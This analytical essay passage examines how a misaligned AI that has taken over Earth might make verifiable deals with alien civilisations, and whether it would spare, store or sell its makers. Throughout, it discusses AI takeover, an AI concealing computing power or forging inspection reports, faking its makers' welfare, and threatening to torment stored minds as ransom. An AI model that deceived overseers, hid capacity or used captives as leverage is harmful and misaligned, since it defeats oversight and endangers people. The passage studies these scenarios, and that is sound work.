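A territorial split needs the least trust. Each side can see whether the other has crossed the border, and if defenders have the advantage, forces already in place can stop an intruder. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that if star systems strongly favour the defender, whoever holds them at the start could in principle hold them indefinitely. But border defences use up resources, and they can't enforce a promise by the AI about what it does in its own territory.

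The earlier example of structures that serve both goals depends on such a promise from each side. The AI holds 58 galaxies and the aliens hold 42. A galaxy filled with these structures is worth 0.7 of a galaxy to each side. The table shows each side's payoff in galaxies, with the AI's first.

| | Aliens keep their promise | Aliens cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI keeps its promise** | 70 / 70 | 40.6 / 82.6 |
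| **AI cheats** | 87.4 / 29.4 | 58 / 42 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, the AI gets 17.4 more by cheating and the aliens get 12.6 more. If they choose once, and neither can make its choice depend on the other's, both cheat. The AI ends up with 58 and the aliens with 42, although both would prefer 70.

### Programs that read each other's code

The result can change if each side leaves the decision to a computer program that reads the other side's program first. The simplest suitable program keeps the promise if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise cheats. If both sides submit it, both keep their promises. If the AI submits anything else, the aliens' program cheats and the AI gets at most 58, so the AI has no reason to switch. The aliens have no reason to switch either.

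In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the copy-matching program back to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates. Programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. In this example, those minimums are 58 and 42, so the theorem also allows a deal in which the AI always keeps its promise and the aliens keep theirs with only 60% probability. That deal gives the AI about 58 and the aliens about 75. The two sides therefore still have to bargain over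 which deal to make, even though reading code can make a deal hold.

Copy-matching is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if someone adds a comment to one program's code, the other program no longer recognises it as a copy and defects. Two civilisations that have never met will not write identical programs, so copy-matching would not work between them.

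One sturdier program keeps its promise if it can prove that the other program will do the same. Two such programs can cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Let the statement be that both programs keep their promises. If a proof existed, each program would find it and keep its promise, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove the statement. Both programs then find the proof and cooperate. Oesterheld notes that Critch extended the result to programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, which real computers can do.

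Another program relies on simulation. It usually simulates the other program and copies its choice, but with a small probability it keeps its promise without simulating. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs keeps its promise without simulating further. If the probability is 5%, the chain has 19 nested simulations on average. The probability can't be too high, or the other side could gain by cheating. In this example, the AI would do better by cheating if the aliens' program kept its promise without simulating more than 41% of the time.

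Oesterheld proved that the proof-based and simulation-based programs also cooperate with each other, although one cautious variant does so only with suitable settings. The result matters because two strangers are unlikely to have chosen the same method.

Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program as hard to interpret as a large neural network. Simulation avoids this problem, but with three or more players the process may never end, because each simulation can start almost two more on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers. They also prove that without a shared sequence, simulation-based programs cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. An AI with several neighbours would have to deal with this problem.

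### Whether the code on display is the code in charge

These theorems assume that each program receives the other's true code. In the forum discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code*, participants asked how one AI could convince another that it had shared its true code. One answered that which code an AI runs is an ordinary fact about the world, which the other AI could learn by attaching instruments to the processors and reconstructing the program from the readings. Another proposed logs that the other side could audit at any time.

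The second participant acknowledged that a log can show an AI is running the agreed program but not that it is running nothing else. Inspectors could estimate the AI's total computing power and make it use whatever the program didn't need on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. A critic replied that the AI might know a faster way to solve the puzzles, which would leave it with spare capacity. The inspectors would also have to find all of its computers, and an AI with 1.3 million galaxies could hide a superintelligence in any one of them.

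Yudkowsky and Soares are more optimistic. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that two AIs might inspect each other's minds to check that they are honest, though they don't explain how the inspection would work. If that proves hard, the AIs might redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly oversee the construction of a third AI that both trust. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this may seem like a lot of trouble, but think being able to guarantee deals could be worth it. They are writing about AIs on Earth, and want to show that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting humans'.

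One objection, raised in a forum essay, is that letting the other side inspect one's mind is risky because it could expose capabilities, goals and weaknesses. When two strangers meet, neither knows which is more advanced or more deceptive. A sufficiently deceptive AI could look trustworthy under inspection while concealing its real aims.

This is a strong objection to full inspection, which would also weaken the bargaining position of some honest parties. Aliens who gain little from resources beyond a certain point could no longer pass as valuing every additional unit equally, and aliens who care about suffering would show the AI exactly how to threaten them. Each side could instead reveal only the system that carries out the treaty, but the other would then have to trust that this system was really in charge.

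Inspection doesn't have to be perfect, though. A participant in the forum discussion compared it to an airport checkpoint, whose designers don't need to outwit every smuggler as long as they make smuggling more trouble than it is worth. How reliable inspection must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the example, an AI that keeps its promise and is cheated still has 40.6, so it should prefer the deal to separate territories if it is at least 59% sure the aliens will keep their promise. If the inspection gave dishonest aliens the means to destroy the AI, it would need to be at least 83% sure.

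### Building a third AI together

If the two sides built a successor together, they would not need to understand a mind that someone else designed. They would agree on a design, watch each other build it, hand over their resources to it and shut themselves down. One participant in the discussion thought they should build it on neutral ground, where they would have equal control of the surroundings and would not have to expose their own systems to spies.

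Another participant thought a joint successor would not remove the need for checking, because either side could secretly build a second successor or fail to shut down. If the joint successor needed a copy in each side's territory, the copies might also diverge. Defenders of the idea replied that the joint successor would outcompete the originals, but this assumes that the originals have already handed over most of their resources.

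In an early model of the idea, from another discussion on the same forum, a secure service builds a machine from whatever program the players submit. The players can then transfer their resources to the machine. In equilibrium, they all submit the same program and make the transfer. The model shows why both sides would use such a service if it existed, but not how to make one secure.

Distance makes the handover harder. A successor built at the first point of contact would be 534 million light-years from the AI's home system, and the old AI would still control its other 1.3 million galaxies. The aliens would need to verify the transfer throughout that territory. Until then, the successor would control only what the two sides had brought to the border.

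### Hostages and exchange in stages

The sides could also remove the incentive to cheat without inspecting each other's minds. The forum discussion gives the example of two hostile governments meeting in a neutral country to exchange hostages. Each brings extra hostages and announces that it will shoot them if the exchange goes badly. One participant observed that this changes the payoffs and may be easier than proving anything about code.

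To deter cheating in the example, the AI would have to hand over, as a hostage, something it values at more than 17.4 galaxies, and the aliens something they value at more than 12.6. If the aliens had only an even chance of catching the AI cheating, it would have to hand over something it values at more than 34.8. A good hostage is also worth little to whoever holds it, since otherwise the holder may invent a violation and keep it. Finished paperclips would work well as the AI's hostage, because the AI values them and the aliens have little use for them.

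Exchanging in stages reduces how much each side has to trust the other at any one time. Each side fills a few galaxies with the shared structures and checks the other's work before starting the next batch. A side that cheats gains on one batch but loses cooperation on all the later ones.

If both sides know which batch is the last, however, each will cheat on it. They then have no reason to be honest on the batch before, and so on back to the first. They can avoid this if neither side knows which batch will be the last. Suppose that all batches are equally valuable and that the arrangement ends as soon as anyone cheats. The AI should then keep its promise as long as there is at least a 59% chance of another batch, while the aliens need only a 31% chance. But each side must be able to inspect one batch before it starts the next, and inspecting a batch far from the border could take hundreds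 of millions of years.

### How many messages the universe allows

Even parties with unlimited patience can exchange only so many messages, because cosmic expansion eventually carries distant galaxies out of reach. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance that light leaving today can ever cover, about 16.6 billion light-years, as a budget. A probe that travels a distance R at a fraction v of light speed uses up R/v of it, and each later signal uses up R. The number of one-way signals that a new settlement and its home can exchange is therefore

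n = 16.6 billion/R − 1/v.

For NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy not bound to our group by gravity, this gives about 2,770 signals, or half as many round trips. The number falls to about 1,510 for the nearest separate group of galaxies and about 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away. Signals between galaxies that gravity holds together have no such limit.

The AI and the aliens would have far fewer chances to talk. If the aliens in the running example began expanding today, light leaving at the time of contact could only ever cover about 16 billion light-years. The two home systems are 1 billion light-years apart, so they could exchange at most 16 one-way messages, or eight round trips. A delegation at the border could consult the AI's home system 15 times.

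Distance limits how many messages the two sides can exchange, but not how long each message can be. One message could contain an entire treaty or a copy of a mind. Delegations at the border could negotiate quickly, but they would need authority to commit their entire side. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay on norms among advanced civilisations, suggests that long delays could make dealings across such distances effectively one-shot.

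### Whether distant parts would keep the deal

When the two regions first touch, the far side of the AI's frontier is 1,068 million light-years from the border and moving away at 0.8 of light speed. Even in static space, news of the treaty would take more than 5 billion years to catch up with it. Until then, the probes there will follow the instructions they left with, so the treaty can bind them from the start only if those instructions tell them to honour deals made elsewhere.

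Most colonies might never be able to report back. By Olson's formula, a civilisation that expands at 80% of light speed without meeting any neighbours will settle 83% of its final volume too late for even one signal to reach home. The problem is smaller in a crowded universe. If neighbours confined the AI to a region 3 billion light-years across, its home system could still exchange about nine messages with a newly settled colony at the edge.

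Olson notes that an AI that cared only about its home system would gain nothing from colonies that could never contact it. Colonies that each had their own reasons to expand would keep expanding even if their values drifted. A paperclip maximiser would also keep expanding, because it values paperclips it will never see. But its colonies would honour a treaty only if they still shared its policy on treaties. Digital error correction could keep a goal or a promise intact for a very long time, but it wouldn't stop a colony from deliberately changing its policy or deciding that new circumstances had made the treaty void.

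*Far coordination*, a forum post, suggests that distant parts of a civilisation could predict each other's decisions by simulating each other. They could reconnect every million years or so to correct any drift. The post describes this as feasible between stars but fraught between galaxies.

If one of the AI's colonies broke the treaty, the aliens couldn't easily tell whether it had rebelled or was following secret orders. A treaty that held the whole AI responsible could start a vast war over one rogue galaxy. Punishing only the guilty galaxy would be safer, but it would let the AI use supposed rebels to test how much it could get away with.

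Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes superintelligent surveillance on each probe. One reason is that a reckless civilisation might be able to destroy everything within its reach, which would make later punishment useless. Forethought hopes that physics doesn't allow this. The two sides could adapt the idea by equipping every new probe with an inspector they both trust, but probes already in flight at contact would have none.

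### Violations deep inside the AI's territory

From the border, the aliens see the AI's home system as it was 534 million years ago. If the AI breaks a promise there, a fleet that leaves the border as soon as the evidence arrives will need another 668 million years to reach the system. The aliens can retaliate sooner by attacking galaxies near the border. Suppose the AI discounts future gains and losses by one billionth per year. Then, even if detection is certain, a penalty must be about 1.7 times the gain from cheating to deter it if imposed at the border, and about 3.3 times the gain if imposed at the home system.

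A breach of the agreement could easily go undetected. Telescopes might show whether the AI has dismantled a galaxy's stars, because this would change the galaxy's light and heat, but they probably couldn't distinguish a structure that serves both sides' goals from one that serves only the AI's. *What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests that norms between neighbours might therefore cover only what each can verify where their territories meet.

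Inspectors could find widespread cheating without visiting every galaxy. If the AI broke its promise in 1% of its galaxies, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one where it cheated. If it cheated in only 13 of its 1.3 million galaxies, the inspectors would have to visit more than 250,000 to have the same chance of finding one.

Visiting inspectors would also give the AI enough warning to hide the evidence. If they travelled 500 million light-years at 0.8 of light speed, they would arrive 125 million years after the light from their departure. Inspectors who lived in the AI's galaxies would be harder to fool, though the AI could capture them or forge their reports. A promise about a few planets, such as one to spare the AI's surviving makers, would be especially hard to check without permanent inspectors there.

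## What could survive or be bought inside the AI's territory

Before the aliens consider how to enforce a promise to spare the AI's makers, they have to decide how much that promise is worth to them. The makers could not offer the AI enough to secure it themselves. Yudkowsky explains why in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, answering people who expect the theory of comparative advantage to protect humanity. The theory shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but not that the stronger country gains more by trading than by taking the weaker one's land. An AI could probably make more of what it wants from the sunlight that falls on Earth than humans could make for it, so someone else would have to offer the AI something in exchange for human survival.

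### Why the aliens would not buy good worlds in bulk

Soares doubts that outsiders would trade for much inside the AI's territory. A commenter on his 2022 post about paperclip maximisers suggested that humans in other branches of the universe might rescue humans in ours. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches, so humanity might control its AI in some and lose control in others. Humans who kept control would make paperclips in their branch, and in exchange the AI in ours would make room for good lives. Soares saw no reason for them to do this, because they could use the resources needed for half a universe of paperclips to create half a universe of good lives in their own branch.

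He was discussing parties that can never meet, but the argument also applies at a border. Suppose the AI holds 58 galaxies and the aliens hold 42. The aliens fill one of theirs with paperclips, and in exchange the AI fills one of its own with flourishing minds. There are still 58 galaxies of paperclips and 42 of flourishing minds, but each side now has to check what the other is doing deep inside the other's territory. If checking uses any resources, the trade leaves both worse off.

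The argument is stronger at a border than between branches, because neighbours can hand over galaxies. Aliens who want more flourishing minds can ask the AI for another galaxy and create the minds there themselves, without trusting the AI to create the right kind. If some galaxies are worth more to one side than to the other, the treaty can assign them accordingly. Structures that serve both sides' goals would be an exception, if they exist.

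### What the aliens could not make at home

Soares's argument works only if the aliens can get the same thing by spending their resources at home. They can't get Earth itself that way, or the people who were alive when the AI took over. Aliens who merely want some humans to exist could grow them from a genome, but if they want those particular people to live, they must deal with whoever holds them or holds records detailed enough to restore them.

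Another commenter on Soares's post pointed out that the aliens might not regard a restored copy as the same person. They would then have to give the AI something in exchange for keeping people physically alive, which takes more resources than storing scans of their brains.

The aliens also can't prevent suffering elsewhere by creating happy minds at home. Suppose the AI's factories run on minds that suffer, and each galaxy of these factories is as bad for the aliens as losing ten galaxies of their own. If a harmless design made 1% fewer paperclips, switching one galaxy to it would lose the AI the equivalent of 0.01 galaxies and gain the aliens the equivalent of 10. Both sides would be better off if the aliens gave the AI almost any amount between 0.01 and 10 galaxies in return for the switch. No other trade gives compassionate aliens as much for what they give up, but it also gives the AI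 a reason to invent harms so that it can be compensated for stopping them.

Bulk trade fails because the aliens give up about as many resources for a good world in the AI's territory as they would for one at home. They might do much better with concessions that require the AI to give up very little, such as leaving one inhabited planet alone.

### What small concessions would cost

Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that fraction of its energy to leave a gap for Earth. Keeping only the people alive would take far less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion need 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth. (Growing food would take more.)

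Letting humans have the whole solar system would use more of the AI's resources, but Soares uses a figure of just 10⁻²⁴ of everything the AI could reach. The AI in the running example eventually gets at least 10 billion galaxies if there are no other neighbours. If each contained 100 billion stars, one star system would be about 10⁻²¹ of its territory, which is still tiny despite being a thousand times Soares's figure.

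An AI that spared humanity would lose much more from delaying its industrial growth than from leaving Earth its sunlight. Building industry as fast as possible would probably make Earth uninhabitable, so keeping people alive may require the AI to slow down or build shelters first. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He estimates that killing humanity would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources.

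His range agrees with the geometry of expansion. If the AI expands at 0.8 of light speed, a year's delay shortens its maximum radius of about 13.4 billion light-years by 0.8 light-years, which reduces its volume by about 1.8 parts in 10 billion. A month's delay reduces the volume by about 1.5 parts in 100 billion. The table converts these fractions into star systems, assuming that the AI would otherwise get 10 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each.

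| What the AI gives up | Share of its territory | Equivalent in star systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunlight for Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ | less than a billionth of one |
| The solar system | 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| One month at the start | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 15 billion |
| One year at the start | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 180 billion |

A month's delay costs about 0.15 galaxies. Whether that counts as cheap depends on whether the AI thinks in fractions or in stars.

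### Why a low price is not enough

Yudkowsky compares asking the AI for Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford any one such request, but he would run out of money before granting three billion of them, so he will pay only if he wants what the money buys. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from human spending. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on goals they hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well.

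Which comparison fits depends on the AI's goals. A paperclip maximiser has no interest in humans and wouldn't give up even one star without getting something in return. An AI with many half-formed preferences left over from training might let its makers survive, though Soares thinks it would probably change them into something it liked better.

A mild preference for human survival might also make no difference. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, discusses such small motives in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. One reader objected that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant caring enough to give up a billionth of one's resources, and a mild preference might not be that strong.

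If the AI has no such preference, it will spare people only if it expects someone to give it something in return. In the running example, it has to decide whether to spare them about 668 million years before contact, long before it first sees the aliens leave home.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that anyone will ever trade for living humans. A month's delay would lose it 0.15 galaxies, so it must expect to receive more than 15 galaxies in such a trade. By the time it bargained with the aliens, it would already have lost the 0.15 galaxies and would have no use for the humans, so sides with linear utility using Nash's rule would settle on half of what the humans were worth to the aliens. The AI would therefore spare the humans only if it expected the aliens to value them at more than 30 galaxies.

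Thirty galaxies are about three billionths of what the aliens would eventually own. By Christiano's comparison, this is like humanity spending $300,000 a year. Many human charities raise more than that, so the aliens wouldn't have to be unusually altruistic.

Impatience could still prevent the deal. If the AI discounts the future by one billionth per year, compensation at contact is worth about half its face value when the AI makes its choice. At one hundred-millionth per year, it is worth about a thousandth. An AI that discounts by even 1% per year, as human investors often do, would ignore the compensation.

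An AI with rivals would also lose more by delaying. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a few days' lead could give one AI a much larger share of everything. An AI in such a race might lose far more than 0.15 galaxies by slowing down for a month.

Soares mainly doubts that there would be demand. The aliens could spend the same resources on anything else they value, and he asks why anyone would pay for humans instead of giant gold obelisks. This is a good reason not to expect a high price, but a less convincing reason for the AI to destroy every record of humanity. The AI can wait for a customer before making obelisks, but it can't recover a human mind once the information is gone.

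### Selling stored minds

Soares thinks the AI might scan human brains before it destroys them, in case aliens later want to buy the scans. Friendly aliens might then revive the people and give them a small part of the aliens' territory. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he calls this plausible, though in another discussion he doubted it was more likely than not.

Scans avoid most of the loss from delay. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive only as uploads (minds run on computers) would take around a trillionth of the AI's resources, or perhaps less. In the running example, that is 0.01 galaxies. With a 1% chance of finding a buyer, the AI would need to expect to receive more than one galaxy from that buyer, so the minds would have to be worth more than two galaxies to the aliens.

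Dormant scans should take even fewer resources to keep. If storing them took the resources of one star system, the AI would keep them if it saw even a one-in-50-billion chance of selling them for half a galaxy. Soares argues that a superintelligence could become extremely confident about how its makers think by studying their brains. But it can't study aliens it has never seen, so it would be hard to be nearly as confident that none of them would buy the scans.

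Selling scans would also work over such long distances, because probes could carry copies to every frontier. Without those copies, the aliens would have to wait more than 500 million years for a message from Earth.

Soares doesn't count any of this as a success. Humanity would have lost everything it could have built and would be relying on the compassion of strangers. He also expects the process to involve something most people would call death, and asks what happens if the AI sells several copies of the same person, or if the aliens alter a person's mind before reviving them. A commenter added that bidders other than kind aliens might want human minds for frightening purposes.

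Even kind buyers could harm the people they revive. Soares worries that aliens might give each revived human freedom and a budget of wishes, without realising how many people would destroy themselves as a result. The aliens might understand humans better if the AI stored human history and literature along with the brains, but they would still have to interpret those records.

### How many people might survive

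Greenblatt is more hopeful than Soares about survival. He estimates in his notes that if a misaligned AI takes over, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of the extinction risk. The takeover itself adds about 5, and the possibility that the AI actively wants to kill people, or do something equally bad to them, adds about 4.

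Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small reason to keep humans alive, and 20% likely that small reasons wouldn't be enough. That gives a chance of about 70% (0.85 × 0.8) that small reasons exist and suffice. Payment by aliens is only one of these reasons. The AI might also care slightly about humans, or make a deal with distant agents it will never meet. Greenblatt doesn't estimate how much each reason contributes, so the 70% is not the probability that aliens will pay.

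His estimates also cover only the first 300 years after the takeover, because he defines extinction as the death of every human within that period. Contact in the running example comes hundreds of millions of years later, so a future buyer can affect his figures only if the AI expects one. If the AI spared humans for that reason, it would have to support their descendants until contact, and it could stop whenever it decided that no buyer was coming.

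Some of the apparent disagreement between Greenblatt and Soares is about what counts as death. Greenblatt doesn't count someone as dead if the AI uploads them and they would accept this on reflection. Soares would probably count many of the same people as dead, especially if their minds were stored for hundreds of millions of years. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and agrees that a takeover would probably make the future much worse even if everyone lived.

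### Sparing one's makers as a signal

An AI might hope to get trust from aliens as well as payment. The forum essay that warns against letting strangers inspect one's mind suggests that an AI could earn this trust by preserving its makers. Killing them is irreversible, and neighbours might see an AI that did so as too ruthless to deal with. The case is weakest for an AI that considers only what its choice will cause, and strongest for one that expects similar minds elsewhere to reason the same way and so treats its choice as setting a policy for all of them.

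According to the essay, sparing humans may be too small a sacrifice to prove much. In the earlier example of structures that serve both goals, the AI could gain 17.4 galaxies by secretly breaking its promise. If giving up a hundred-billionth of its territory to spare humans would win the aliens' trust, a dishonest AI would do it as readily as an honest one. Sparing its makers would show the aliens that the AI plans ahead, but not that it keeps its word.

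Generous treatment of its makers would be a better signal. If the AI had given them 5% of its territory, the aliens could at least conclude that it was willing to give up a lot. But a paperclip maximiser would give up that much only if it expected to gain at least as much in return, so a signal strong enough to impress the aliens may require the AI to give up more than it expects to gain.

The AI might also fake its makers' welfare. The essay quotes a friend of the writer who asked whether humans might be "nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras". It admits to having no strong reply beyond the hope that an honest AI would welcome outside observers. Letting the aliens meet some humans at the border would not solve the problem, since the AI could choose the happiest ones or make them happy for the occasion.

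Preservation by the AI could mean anything from a flourishing society to bare subsistence with no say over the future. According to the essay, some ethical views hold that a long, joyless survival would be worse than a quick end. An AI that wanted only to show aliens that its makers were alive would have little reason to give its makers more than survival.

### Designing an AI that others can influence

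The AI's makers might improve their odds of surviving before they lose control. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) proposes giving an AI a second goal that it cannot satisfy alone but that other civilisations can satisfy using very few resources. The object of this goal, which he calls a "cookie", might be a particular one-megabyte data file that the AI wants every alien superintelligence to produce. The AI would then do favours for aliens who produced the file, and some of them might ask the AI to look after its makers.

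Bostrom combines the goals in the formula

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂,

where U₁ is the main goal (and at least zero), U₂ is the fraction of alien superintelligences that have made a cookie, and γ is the weight on cookies. The tiny number ε keeps the AI interested in cookies even if U₁ is zero. The design is a precaution against failure. If the makers try to build their own values into U₁ and get a paperclip maximiser instead, it will still want to please others.

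In Bostrom's example, the AI controls 100 billion galaxies and γ is 0.1. If trade raises U₂ from 0 to 0.01, the AI's utility grows by a factor of 1.001, so it should be willing to give up about 0.1% of its territory, or 100 million galaxies. (Bostrom says a billion, which seems to be a slip.) He then supposes that the aliens capture only 1% of the gains, only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and those values make up only 1% of their decision-making power. This still leaves a thousand galaxies for humans on his figures, or a hundred with the correction.

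Bostrom designed the scheme for civilisations that never communicate and have to guess what others want. It would be simpler at a border, where the AI could tell the aliens which file it wanted and watch them make it. He suggests that the AI should count only its nearest neighbours. If it counted ten, one neighbour's file would raise U₂ by 0.1, and the AI would give up to about 1% of its territory for it, or 0.57 galaxies out of 58. The aliens could keep that territory or have it used to help humans, so a rescue would still depend on whether they wanted one.

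If each superintelligence has equal influence, aliens have a reason to create many copies of themselves, and they might waste as much competing for influence as the influence is worth. Bostrom would therefore count only superintelligences that originated independently. But this gives existing ones a reason to stop others from arising, so that they keep a larger share of the influence. Humans would also have to build the second goal correctly into an AI whose main goal they had got wrong.

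### Insurance against losing control

Civilisations might instead agree to rescue one another. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* explains that if two parties dislike risk and their luck isn't perfectly correlated, there is in principle some risk-sharing deal that both prefer to no deal. Here, each civilisation that keeps control of its AI would give the misaligned AIs it meets something they want in exchange for sparing or reviving their makers, whereas MSRayne's pledge is to fight such AIs.

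Suppose that each civilisation has a two-thirds chance of keeping control, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate for humanity, and that failures are independent. Without insurance, a civilisation loses everything with probability 1/3. If it has one neighbour that would rescue it whenever possible, the probability falls to 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%. With three such neighbours, it falls to about 1%. If all the civilisations fail for the same reason, however, none is left to rescue the others.

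The pact's value also depends on how quickly a civilisation's goals saturate. If they saturate so early that a small, secure home is worth half as much as the best possible future, the pact with one neighbour adds 2/9 × 1/2, or about 11%, of the value of that best future. If the goals are linear, a tiny home is worth almost nothing, and the civilisation would be better off keeping the premium.

Greenblatt and Soares argued about a larger version of this pact among civilisations that may never meet. It is related to the older idea that successful civilisations might simulate misaligned AIs and reward those that spared their makers. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces that idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

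In Soares's summary of Greenblatt's proposal, each successful civilisation devotes a millionth of its resources to rescues. Even if only one civilisation in a thousand succeeds, and distance and other losses reduce the value by another factor of a thousand, each failed civilisation still gets a trillionth of its universe.

Among other objections, Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who asks to join a health-insurance pool. Greenblatt replied that everyone would want to join at the age of ten, before knowing who would smoke. He also argued that even if alignment turned out to be very hard, more than one in a thousand civilisations that now look as competent as humanity would probably succeed, and they could use their resources to save the rest. Soares suspected that failures would be much more closely correlated than this. Both were guessing, because nobody has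 data on how civilisations fail.

Another of Soares's objections, that distant civilisations don't know which AIs exist or what they want, is much weaker at a border. He thinks the losses from this uncertainty grow exponentially, but aliens who meet the AI can ask what it wants, and they may be able to examine records of how its makers lost control. This makes a local rescue easier to imagine than one arranged with a distant part of reality, and Soares himself thinks people who hope for a rescue should start with aliens at the border.

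As with MSRayne's pledge, a civilisation that has kept control no longer needs the pact's protection, and nothing would force it to honour the pact. Soares thinks some competent civilisations would do so anyway, because they would care about what happens in the histories where they failed. Others might not, and the AI would have to guess, hundreds of millions of years before the meeting, which kind it would meet.

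A reliable pact might also make civilisations less careful. If a civilisation values being rescued half as much as the best possible future, a guaranteed rescue would halve its loss from building an AI that escaped its control. The insurers could refuse to cover reckless civilisations, but then the AI would have less reason to spare any civilisation that might be judged reckless.

### The ransom problem

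Paying for captives can encourage the AI to take or create more of them. If the aliens offered a fixed price for each stored human mind, the AI would offer them the same eight billion people a thousand times over, because copying a mind takes few resources. It could also create new people just to sell them. The aliens would do better to make one payment for each civilisation, regardless of the number of copies.

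Paying a paperclip maximiser for scans of a planet's inhabitants is less likely to encourage conquest than paying a human kidnapper is to encourage kidnapping, because the AI already wants every star it can reach. Payment wouldn't make it destroy more planets, but would give it a reason to record the inhabitants first. The danger is greater near the border, where the AI might raid the aliens' own settlements for captives if it learned that they would pay even for strangers.

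The AI's worst incentive is to threaten the people it holds. If it had planned to delete its scans of them, it might instead threaten to run them in torment, which could lead the aliens to offer far more for them. Diffractor's test distinguishes deletion from torment fairly well. Deleting the scans would free up storage, so the AI might do it even if nobody cared. Tormenting the minds would use up resources only to frighten the aliens, so they should treat it as a threat, with all the difficulties of refusing one.

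The aliens could announce that they will pay for people whom the AI has treated well, and nothing for those it has harmed. A paperclip maximiser that expected such buyers would have a reason to treat its makers well from the start. But the announcement can't reach the AI in time, so it would have to predict the policy before hearing of it. If even one earlier neighbour had paid it to stop torturing people, the AI might instead learn that harming them is profitable.

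Another drawback of buying a stored mind is that the AI can sell a copy of the scan and secretly keep the original, whereas it no longer has a living person once it hands them over. The aliens might revive all of humanity on a peaceful world of its own and still not know whether the AI held another copy of everyone.
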